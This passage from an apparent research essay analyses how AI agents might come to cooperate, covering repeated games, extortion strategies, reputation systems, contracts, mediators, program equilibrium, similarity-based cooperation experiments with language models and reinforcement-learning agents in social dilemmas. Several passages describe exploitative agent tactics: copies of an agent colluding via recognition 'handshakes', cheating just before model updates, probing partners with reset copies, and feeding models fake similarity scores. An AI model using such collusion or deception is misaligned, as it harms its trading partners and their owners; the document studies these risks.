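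*Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* adds that in larger populations players have trouble remembering every past dealing and are prone to misreading a partner's behaviour. Software has less trouble remembering, but it still can't retaliate against a partner it never meets again.

### Too many equilibria

The best-known general result about repeated games is the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. If the future matters enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone. In the swap, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting, so there is an equilibrium in which both agents average 2. There is also one in which the courier's agent defects every third round while the studio's agent always cooperates, which gives them averages of 2.33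 and 1.33. The studio's agent has no reason to object if it expects that doing so would leave it with an average of 1.

Permanent defection is still an equilibrium for any δ. For premise 2, this means repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely.

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak found a partial reason to expect the better outcome. They asked how large a group of newcomers a population can resist when successful strategies spread. No population can resist every group as large as itself. But as δ approaches 1, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate immediately come close to that limit, and every strategy that comes close cooperates almost all the time. The result assumes that players make no errors, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a long series of small invasions can still wear a population down.

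### Strategies that extort

William Press and Freeman Dyson's 2012 paper *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* proves that a player can fix the ratio between its own long-run payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists were surprised that a player could enforce an unequal split this way.

An example for the swap is simple to build. The courier's agent always defects after the studio's agent has defected. After the studio's agent has cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.8. If the studio's agent cooperates in a share x of the rounds, the long-run averages are:

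- courier's agent: 1 + 2x − 0.8x = 1 + 1.2x
- studio's agent: 1 + 2(0.8x) − x = 1 + 0.6x

The courier's agent always takes two-thirds of the gain over mutual defection. The studio's agent still does best by cooperating every time, which gives it a score of 1.6 and the courier's agent 2.2. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will end up cooperating every time. The strategy doesn't look like a threat either, because from outside it resembles a slightly unreliable tit for tat.

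Several replies pointed out that extortion does badly when a whole population adopts it. Two extortioners sometimes fail to return each other's cooperation and never forgive, so they end up in mutual defection. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution, though extortioners can help cooperation get started. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) considers extortioners that avoid mutual defection by recognising one another, but predicts that other strategies will evolve to get around this recognition.

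Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies. Like an extortioner, a generous player ties the two players' payoffs together, but it takes the larger share of the loss when they fall short of full cooperation. In simulated populations of 100, strategies evolved from extortion to generosity. The generosity has to be limited, because in a large population a generous strategy is safe from replacement only if an opponent that departs from full cooperation loses at least about half as much as the generous player does. Extortion did succeed in very small populations, which may be relevant to a market with two or three dominant agents.

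People resist extortion even when giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them what their opponent was. Half faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. The extortionate programs outscored their partners but earned less than the generous programs did, because students cooperated with them in only 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent for the generous programs. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often gave up about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029.

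*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that the students may have had too little opportunity to learn. Hilbe and his co-authors had already considered this. The generous programs were as complicated as the extortionate ones and gave similar financial incentives to cooperate, so slow learning alone doesn't explain why students cooperated with them twice as often. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people played each other and many tried to extort. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts destroyed cooperation.

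AI agents may be more exposed to extortion than the students were. Hilbe and colleagues note that in theory an extortioner succeeds if it sticks to its strategy or adapts more slowly than its partner. A program that its owner never updates meets this condition when its partner learns from its own score. The students resisted partly because they wanted fairness, but an agent trained only to maximise its own return has no preference for fairness unless somebody adds one.

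### Reputation among strangers

Strangers who will never meet again can still have a reason to cooperate if others find out what they did. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* contrasts direct reciprocity, which depends on each player's memory, with *indirect reciprocity*, which depends on the group's memory. Under indirect reciprocity, an agent cooperates with a stranger now so that other strangers will cooperate with it later.

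Researchers usually study this with the *donation game*, in which a player can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b. The swap is a donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, plus 1 added to every payoff. Suppose everyone cooperates unless they know that their partner is a cheat, and that the chance of knowing a partner's record is q. An agent that cooperates nets b − c per round. A known cheat gets nothing, so an agent that always defects gets b only when its partner doesn't know its record, or (1 − q)b on average. Cooperating is better when:

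q > c/b

For the swap, q must exceed 1/2. This ignores the first round, when a cheat still has a clean record. Including it raises the requirement to δq > c/b, so at δ = 0.8 partners must know the record more than 62.5 per cent of the time. If they always know it, the condition becomes δ > 1/2, the same as for two regular partners, so a market of strangers could sustain cooperation as easily as a long relationship.

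It is harder to decide what the record should count as bad behaviour. The simplest system, *image scoring*, lowers an agent's score whenever it refuses to cooperate. If the courier's agent refuses to trade with a known cheat, its own score falls, so the next honest agent refuses to trade with it and loses standing too. Gilbert Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, points out that refusing to help a cheat damages one's own reputation, but helping one rewards cheating. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later studies found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when players sometimes make mistakes.

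A better rule has to consider whom the agent refused. As *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* observes, people generally approve of helping someone but may disapprove of helping a criminal. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* defines a social norm in these models as a rule for acting on reputations combined with a rule for assigning them. If both rules can depend on whether each party is in good or bad standing, there are 16 possible rules for acting and 256 for judging, which makes 4,096 combinations. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched them and found eight, the "leading eight", that keep nearly everyone cooperating and resist invasion despite errors. These judge an agent in good standing as follows:

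| What the agent did | Image scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a partner in good standing | Good | Good |
| Defected against a partner in good standing | Bad | Bad |
| Defected against a partner in bad standing | Bad | Good |
| Cooperated with a partner in bad standing | Good | The eight differ |

They also let an agent in bad standing recover by cooperating with a partner in good standing, which limits the damage from a mistaken entry.

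To judge a refusal to cooperate, an observer needs to know the standing of the agent that was refused, which depends on earlier judgements about other agents. In Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, cooperation is subgame perfect only when the record includes the past dealings of a partner's partners. With a simpler record, they obtain only a Nash equilibrium. Yet in their experiments, language models cooperated slightly less with the fuller record, so agents may not be able to use all the information the theory requires.

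Observers who keep separate records can also disagree about which agents are honest. If one observer wrongly believes that an agent is honest, it will see a justified refusal to cooperate with that agent as a betrayal, and the disagreement will spread to every later judgement based on it. A shared record prevents this, but a false entry in it misleads every observer.

Letting agents choose partners avoids part of the difficulty, because an agent that trades with someone else hasn't refused anybody. In Roberts's model, image scoring with random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection, but cooperation was almost complete when players could choose whom in their group to help, or choose to help nobody.

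### Cheap new identities

None of this works if an agent that cheats can return under a new name. Suppose a platform trusts newcomers by default and registration is free. An agent can then defect for a payoff of 3, discard its identity, and do the same in the next round, while an honest agent gets 2. Even a complete record of past defections doesn't help, because they are listed under identities that nobody uses any more.

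Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for online marketplaces. The usual remedy is to make newcomers earn trust. In the swap, established agents could defect against each newcomer for one round, while the newcomer has to cooperate to gain admission. An agent that cheats and re-enters as a newcomer then gets 3 followed by 0, instead of the 2 and 2 it would get by cooperating. If the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, the agent gains nothing by cheating.

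Honest newcomers bear the same penalty. Each gets 0 in its first round while its partner gets 3, so the pair produces 3 instead of 4. A platform with many new agents would lose a great deal. An entry fee of 1.25 would also deter cheating at δ = 0.8, since the cheat gains 1 now but has an 80 per cent chance of having to pay the fee again. A refundable deposit would be cheaper for honest agents than a fee, but somebody has to hold it and decide when to keep it. The alternative is an identity that its owner cannot replace, and the technical means for that belong with the protocols for agents.

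An owner can also misuse several identities. At an anniversary tournament in 2004, a group from the University of Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 entries. Its programs recognised each other through a short sequence of opening moves. Most then let one favoured program exploit them and defected against everyone else, and that program won. The organisers later held contests that limited entries per author, though a team from Graz that had tried a similar scheme remarked that such limits are difficult or impossible to enforce. On a marketplace, an owner could use the same method to build a long, flattering record of deals between agents it secretly owns.

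### What differs for AI agents

Most of these models describe players with one body, one memory and a fairly constant character. Software agents may have none of these, and the thresholds show where this difference matters.

If every copy of an agent starts with a clean record, copying gives its owner free new identities. If all copies share one record, one copy's cheating puts the future income of all the others at risk, so the owner has much more to lose. But the owner could have every copy cheat at the same moment, before the record is updated. The gain from cheating then grows in proportion to the loss, so the original threshold applies again.

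Copies may also favour each other. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies to survive in competing populations. The strategies best at keeping others out had evolved a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which they recognised their own kind. Members of such a group can cooperate with each other while defecting against everyone else. An outsider can also learn to imitate a simple signal and then defect.

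An agent's record is useful because past behaviour predicts future behaviour, but a developer can change that behaviour overnight by updating the model. If partners forgive the new version for what the old one did, an owner can cheat just before each update. An announced retirement date also gives a version a known last round, when it has no future cooperation to lose by cheating. Attaching the record to the company that runs the agent reduces both problems, because the company expects to stay in business after the version is replaced.

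*Very fast rounds.* Agents that trade once a second for a day play 86,400 rounds, which makes δ almost 1. This satisfies every threshold in this section only if the victim notices cheating quickly. If a cheat can collect T for k rounds before anyone responds, the condition for grim trigger becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where δᵏ is the chance that the relationship lasts until the response. At δ = 0.8, cooperation survives a delay of three rounds but not four. If a person checks the accounts once a day, a full day of trading counts as a single round. Faster trading also produces more errors per day, about 86 for each agent in this example if one move in a thousand is an error.

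*Resettable memory.* An agent that starts each session with no memory cannot reward or punish a partner for what it did in earlier sessions, and partners who know this face the same incentives as in a one-shot game. The agent needs little memory, though. Tit for tat uses only the partner's last move. Stewart and Plotkin cite a proof by Press and Dyson that a player who remembers only the last round gets the same payoff against a partner with a long memory as it would against some partner with a one-round memory. The platform could keep this record for both agents, which would also stop an owner from erasing an inconvenient one. An owner who controls resets can also send fresh copies of its agent against a forgiving partner to measure how many defections the partner lets pass, and then have its main agent defect exactly that often.

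## Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other

Two agents that meet only once cannot reward or punish each other later, but they can still cooperate if they can make commitments beforehand. A *commitment* is a limit that an agent places on its own later choices and that the other agent can rely on.

Suppose the courier's agent binds itself to send the delivery slot whatever happens. This commitment is *unilateral*, because it binds only one agent, and *unconditional*. The studio's agent can then keep its computing hour and get 3, while the courier's agent gets 0. If both agents bound themselves this way, each would get 2, but either could get 3 by letting the other sign and then not signing. A *mutual* commitment therefore needs a clause saying that each signature counts only if the other agent also signs.

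Alternatively, the courier's agent could bind itself to send the slot if and only if it has already received the computing hour. The studio's agent then gets 2 by sending and 1 by keeping, so it sends. This *conditional* commitment works even though only one side makes it. Hume's farmers could have saved both harvests if the farmer who was helped first had been able to bind himself to help in return.

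But this requires one agent to see the other's move before making its own. When both move at once, the condition has to refer to something they can see beforehand, such as a signature on a contract, a decision to use an intermediary, or the other agent's source code.

### Contracts that make defectors pay

A *contract* here is an accepted agreement on payments between players that depend on what each does. Suppose the two agents agree that if only one of them defects, it pays the other 1.5. Their payoffs become:

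| | Studio's agent cooperates | Studio's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Courier's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Courier's agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now gives each agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does, so it is the dominant action. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because an agent would otherwise gain 1 by defecting. If both agents cooperate, neither makes the payment.

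Someone has to find out who defected and collect the payment. If this succeeds with probability q, the expected payment is 1.5q, and the contract works only when q is above two-thirds. A payment of 5 would work whenever q is above one-fifth. But to guarantee that payment, the platform might have to hold a deposit of 5 from each agent for a swap that benefits each by only 1. Poor monitoring therefore requires larger deposits, and the larger payments also make false accusations more expensive. Tewolde and colleagues add that payments are sometimes impossible, for example when an owner values an item for sentimental reasons that a buyer doesn't share.

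It also matters that both sides accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) that players do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each promises payments on its own. The swap helps show why. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 1.2 for cooperating. Both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each gets 2. But either agent could lower its promise to 1.1, still get cooperation, and be 0.1 better off. Each has a reason to keep lowering its promise until it reaches 1, when its partner no longer gains anything by cooperating. A contract that takes effect only when both accept it fixes the payments in advance, so neither agent can lower its own.

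In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024) let learning agents make contracts of this kind. One agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the environment automatically transfers reward between them whenever the contract's conditions apply. The first version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), proves that if the agents have a rich enough choice of contracts and full information about the environment, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest total payoff. This result is stronger than most on cooperation because it rules out bad equilibria as well as establishing a good one.

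The proof relies on having a single proposer, who can take nearly all the gains from cooperation. In the swap, the courier's agent could propose that the studio's agent pay it just under 1 when both cooperate, with a large enough penalty for defecting. The courier's agent would then get almost 3 and the studio's agent just over 1. The studio's agent would accept, because it would get only 1 without a contract. Tewolde and colleagues also note that contracts that exclude inefficient outcomes can distribute the gains very unequally.

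Haupt and colleagues tested the method in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution control and a shared natural resource, and concluded that contracts mitigate the dilemmas. The environment carried out every payment, so the experiments tested whether agents can learn to use contracts but not what happens when an agent refuses to pay.

### Letting a mediator move for you

A *mediator* is a third party that follows a published plan to act for the players who delegate to it, and it needs no power to fine anyone. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe it as a reliable entity that cannot force agents to use it instead of playing directly.

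In the swap, suppose the mediator's plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The courier's agent then gets:

| | If it delegates | If it defects directly | If it cooperates directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Studio's agent delegates** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Studio's agent defects directly** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Studio's agent cooperates directly** | 3 | 3 | 2 |

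Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both when the partner also delegates. An agent can therefore delegate without predicting what its partner will do. But in the middle row, where the studio's agent defects directly, the courier's agent gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, developed the idea for groups, seeking agreements that no coalition of players could profitably break. Groups are harder because one absentee can undo the arrangement. In the three-player public goods game, a mediator could contribute for everyone if all three delegate, giving each 1.5. If it also contributed when only two delegated, those two would get 1 each and the third would get 2, so each player would want to stay out while the others delegated. The mediator therefore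 has to withhold all contributions unless everyone delegates. In a group of a hundred, a single agent whose owner forgot to update it would stop the other ninety-nine from cooperating.

The mediator must also be honest, and the agents must give it control of the delivery slot and the computing hour. Suppose that after both agents delegate, the mediator cheats the courier's agent with probability h by sending its slot and withholding the studio's hour. If the studio's agent delegates, the courier's agent expects 2(1 − h) from delegating and 1 from defecting directly, so it would still delegate as long as h is below one-half. A platform might therefore attract users easily even if it deserves only moderate trust, which would help both new platforms and corrupt ones.

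### Programs that read each other

Software agents can sometimes do without a third party, because each can read the other's source code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then plays the game on the player's behalf. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by replacing its own.

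*Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, uses the simplest cooperative program as its example. The program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player that submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1. So cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game played only once, without payments or a mediator.

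But the program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. Agents from different companies will almost never have identical code. Even two copies of the same language model would fail the test if their owners had given them different instructions.

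A natural remedy is for each program to predict what the other will do. But if both do this by running the other's code, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) replaces simulation with mathematical proof. Its program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

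It is not obvious that two FairBots would cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument that they do, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out for the prisoner's dilemma, goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can verify this from FairBot's code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P".
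3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

No program can exploit FairBot if the formal system proves only true statements, because FairBot then cannot prove that a defector will cooperate. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues also describe a stricter program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

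Caspar Oesterheld made simulation work with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so with ε = 0.05 the chain ends after 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and each level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects would get cooperation from Oesterheld's program only 5 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating.

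Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that his program and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other. This gives reason to hope that separately designed agents could meet a common standard of behaviour without sharing an implementation.

None of this helps if an agent can show one program and run another, for example by displaying FairBot and then always defecting. The platform can prevent this by running the programs itself, but both agents then have to trust the platform, much as they would trust a mediator. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks instead at commitments whose breach the other side can detect by observing the game, such as a promise to disarm. Detection after the fact deters cheating only if a penalty follows, so this approach still depends on deposits or reputation.

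A language model's equivalent of source code is a set of billions of numbers, and no known method can prove from them how the model will act in a new situation. The results on program equilibrium therefore apply less directly to a language-model agent than to a short program to which the agent delegates a single decision.

### Cooperation from similarity

An agent that cannot read its partner's code may still know that the two of them tend to decide alike. Let p be the probability that the studio's agent makes the same choice as the courier's agent. If the courier's agent takes its own choice as evidence of the other's, it expects:

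- from cooperating: 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p
- from defecting: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is better when p is above 3/4.

Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it supports the calculation. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action causes. The courier's choice does not cause the studio's, and defecting adds 1 whatever the studio's agent does, so a causal decision theorist defects even when p is 1. Experiments can show which way language models reason, but they cannot settle which theory is right.

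Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked them to play the prisoner's dilemma once. They collected ten answers from each model at each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at a score of 0 per cent, began to cooperate every time somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and still did so at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further.

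The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperation was self-interested. Many treated the score as the probability p that their partner would make the same choice and used it to calculate an expected payoff. They usually assumed that an unlike partner would defect. This lowers the threshold for cooperation to p = 1/2, because cooperating then gives 2p and defecting gives 1. Kundu and colleagues obtain the same threshold from a formal model in which a partner either changes its strategy along with the player or keeps its old one. They derive the same figure for the three-player public goods game, but the language models cooperated much less there.

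Kundu and colleagues' other findings make similarity scores look less reliable as a basis for real cooperation. Three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. The researchers also told five models which test the score came from. Two of the tests compared only random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25 and 67 per cent of cases respectively when the score was 100 per cent.

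The researchers then computed real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests and had the models play each other. Scores based on moral choices or personality questions recovered about 72 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. Scores based on a difficult knowledge exam, where the models' answers often differed, recovered less than 2 per cent. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations on that exam and judged their similarity themselves, they rated themselves as much more alike and recovered 62 per cent. Agreement on a science exam was presumably never good evidence about cooperation, so neither figure helps much in judging whether the trust was justified. A dishonest agent could get most of these models to cooperate by presenting a high score, and they would have little way to detect the deception. The sample leaned towards inexpensive models, and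 stronger ones may examine the scores more critically.

### Choosing among the possible deals

The most general support for Premise 2, that rules and infrastructure can make cooperation worthwhile for each agent, is Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, which covers mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it, not only to social dilemmas. In such a game, each of these mechanisms can support the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, though repetition and reputation also need a high enough continuation probability.

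The proof uses the same kind of threat as grim trigger. The players propose and approve a mediator or contract that leads to the better outcome, and if anyone departs from the plan, they all return to the original equilibrium.

As in repeated play, universal defection is still an equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which of the better outcomes the players should choose. This second problem is small in the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone can predict mutual defection and see that mutual cooperation is better. In other games, the players may not agree on what would happen without a deal.

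The standard example is the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

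The game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average. But if each player expects the other to swerve, both will refuse the coin toss because they expect 5 without it. Even a player that expects less has a reason to claim that it expects more, because the other player may give way. So two players might still crash even with every commitment device available.

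Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed a way around this. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies to back their demands, the result is a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to make demands without armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before and should settle it in the same way, but nobody gets hurt if their demands clash. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the matching one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed opponent.

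Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone, so the players don't need to agree on a prediction. The argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of each player's payoffs. The second assumption is mathematically natural, but it is less clear whether language models satisfy it, since the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment reacted to a mere change from "similarity" to "difference".

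Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to a version of chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and itself 0. No sensible player would concede, because swerving is always better for it. But the total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the players can use it if they can bind themselves and make payments. They agree to choose tokens marked "dare" and "swerve" instead of acting directly, and to carry out whatever the tokens prescribe:

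| | Second token: dare | Second token: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **First token: dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **First token: swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

When the tokens are "dare" and "swerve", for example, the second player concedes and the first pays it 3, which turns 8 and 0 into 5 and 3. Every payoff in the new table is half the old one plus 2.5, so the balance between risk and reward stays the same. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares with probability 1/6 in both games. Neither player gets less in any cell, and each loses far less in a clash.

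If the players removed the loss from a clash altogether instead of leaving it at −2, they would have less reason to swerve, and a player that had expected its opponent to give way could end up worse off than before.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld even find an improvement for ordinary chicken, without the option to concede. If both tokens say "dare", the players swerve, which gives them a total of 6 instead of −18, and pay the difference of 24 to an outsider. Each player still ends up with −9, so their incentives don't change. They sell the outsider the right to this payment beforehand. If the outsider thinks each player will dare with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, which the players share. Under mild assumptions, a scheme like this can improve essentially any game that is not strictly zero-sum. However, the players must be able to pay 24 in a game where the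 most anyone can win is 5, and must not refuse when the payment is due.

There are usually several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may prefer different ones, so they still have to choose among them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made such improvements much more common, but it also tended to make bargaining over them harder, since the players had more to argue about. Unlike in the original problem, failing to agree leaves the players no worse off than if they had never tried. Random payoffs, like the possible games in Dafoe and colleagues' argument, are a poor guide to how often real conflicts allow safe Pareto improvements.

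### Races to commit first

Commitment can also cause conflict. In the game of chicken, if one player visibly commits to not swerving, its opponent gets 1 by swerving or −9 by crashing. The opponent therefore swerves, and the committed player gets 5. This gives each player a reason to commit first, but if both commit before seeing the other's commitment, they crash.

Suppose that when both players hurry to commit, there is a probability r that both lock in before seeing each other's commitment. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first. Each then expects 3(1 − r) − 9r, or 3 − 12r. A player that waits while the other hurries gets 1, so hurrying is the better response to a player that hurries whenever r is below 1/6. It is also the better response to a player that waits, because a player that hurries alone gets 5, while each gets 3 if both wait and swerve. With r = 0.1, the race is therefore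 itself a prisoner's dilemma, since both players do better by hurrying whatever the other does, but expect only 1.8 each when both hurry.

Readable source code could make such races worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones. The danger comes mainly from unconditional commitments, because two agents that both commit to dare will crash. Agents that each promise to cooperate if the other does can both keep their promises. A platform could reduce the risk by registering only conditional commitments and revealing them simultaneously, but it can't control what agents commit to before they join.

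DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest a clause that agents could add to their programs. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands are incompatible and both programs contain the clause, they replace the bad outcome with one that is better for both. Like other safe Pareto improvements, this does not necessarily remove the temptation to commit early. With the token payoffs above, two players that hurry each expect 4 − 6r and a player that waits gets 3, so they still race whenever r is below 1/6. But when both hurry at r = 0.1, the clause raises each player's expected payoff from 1.8 to 3.4.

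## What agents trained by reinforcement learning do in social dilemmas

Repetition, contracts and mediators can each make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but agents may not reach it. Premise 3 is that real AI agents find cooperation, and keep to it, when it is in their interest. Researchers can test this for reinforcement learning agents by putting several in a dilemma and recording what they end up doing.

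### Why independent learners defect

Suppose the courier's agent cooperates with probability x and the studio's agent with probability y. Averaged over the four outcomes of the swap, the courier's agent expects:

2xy + 0x(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y + 1(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 2y

Many learning algorithms follow the *gradient*, repeatedly making a small change in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. The courier's agent controls only x, and its payoff falls as x rises, whatever y is. Every update therefore lowers x, and by the same reasoning every update by the studio's agent lowers y. If x and y both start at one-half, each agent's expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 1 as they learn to defect. Each agent's own updates raise its payoff, but the other agent's updates lower it by twice as much.

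These are *independent learners*, which treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Repeating the game should help them, since cooperation is then an equilibrium if the agents value future payoffs enough. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* with a discount factor of 0.96. The discount factor plays the same role as the continuation probability δ, and 0.96 is far above the threshold of one-half. Their payoffs are those of the swap minus 3. With 3 added back, pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02 per round over 50 training runs, almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection.

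The reason is that cooperating benefits an agent only if its partner responds to it. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability b after it defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2(a − b), so it is worthwhile when 2δ(a − b) is above 1. At δ = 0.96, the gap between a and b must be more than 0.52. If a and b were drawn at random between 0 and 1, only about 11 per cent of partners would be that responsive. Most untrained agents therefore meet a partner that makes defection the better choice. As both learn to defect whatever happened in the previous round, the gap shrinks to zero and neither has a reason to change. So premise 3 is false for the simplest learners, which don't learn to cooperate even though both would benefit.

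### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In the swap, an agent cooperates by making a single move. Sharing a fishery or keeping a river clean takes many moves, so an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies "cooperate" and "defect" to whole *policies*, the rules by which an agent chooses its action in each situation.

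Researchers test whether a many-step game is a dilemma by training some policies in conditions that produce cooperation and others in conditions that don't. They then play the policies against each other and enter the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. With the payoffs labelled T, R, P and S as in the repeated game, the game is a *sequential social dilemma* if R is above both P and S, 2R is above T + S, and players have a motive to defect. The motive can be greed (T above R), fear (P above S) or both, as in the swap.

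Leibo and colleagues built two social dilemmas as games on a grid. In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey, and each wolf near the capture earns more if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some learned to find each other first, while others found the prey and waited for the other wolf.

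Two of the measurements complicate the theory of repeated games. First, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily in both games. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, removing a rival is an investment that pays off later. Patience supports cooperation when partners reciprocate, but these agents had not learned to reciprocate, so patience made aggression more attractive. Second, agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is hitting a moving rival, and less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together. The networks were tiny, with 32 units per layer by default, so this finding doesn't predict what today's systems will do, but it is evidence against the idea that more capable agents will drift towards cooperation, or away from it, in every kind of dilemma.

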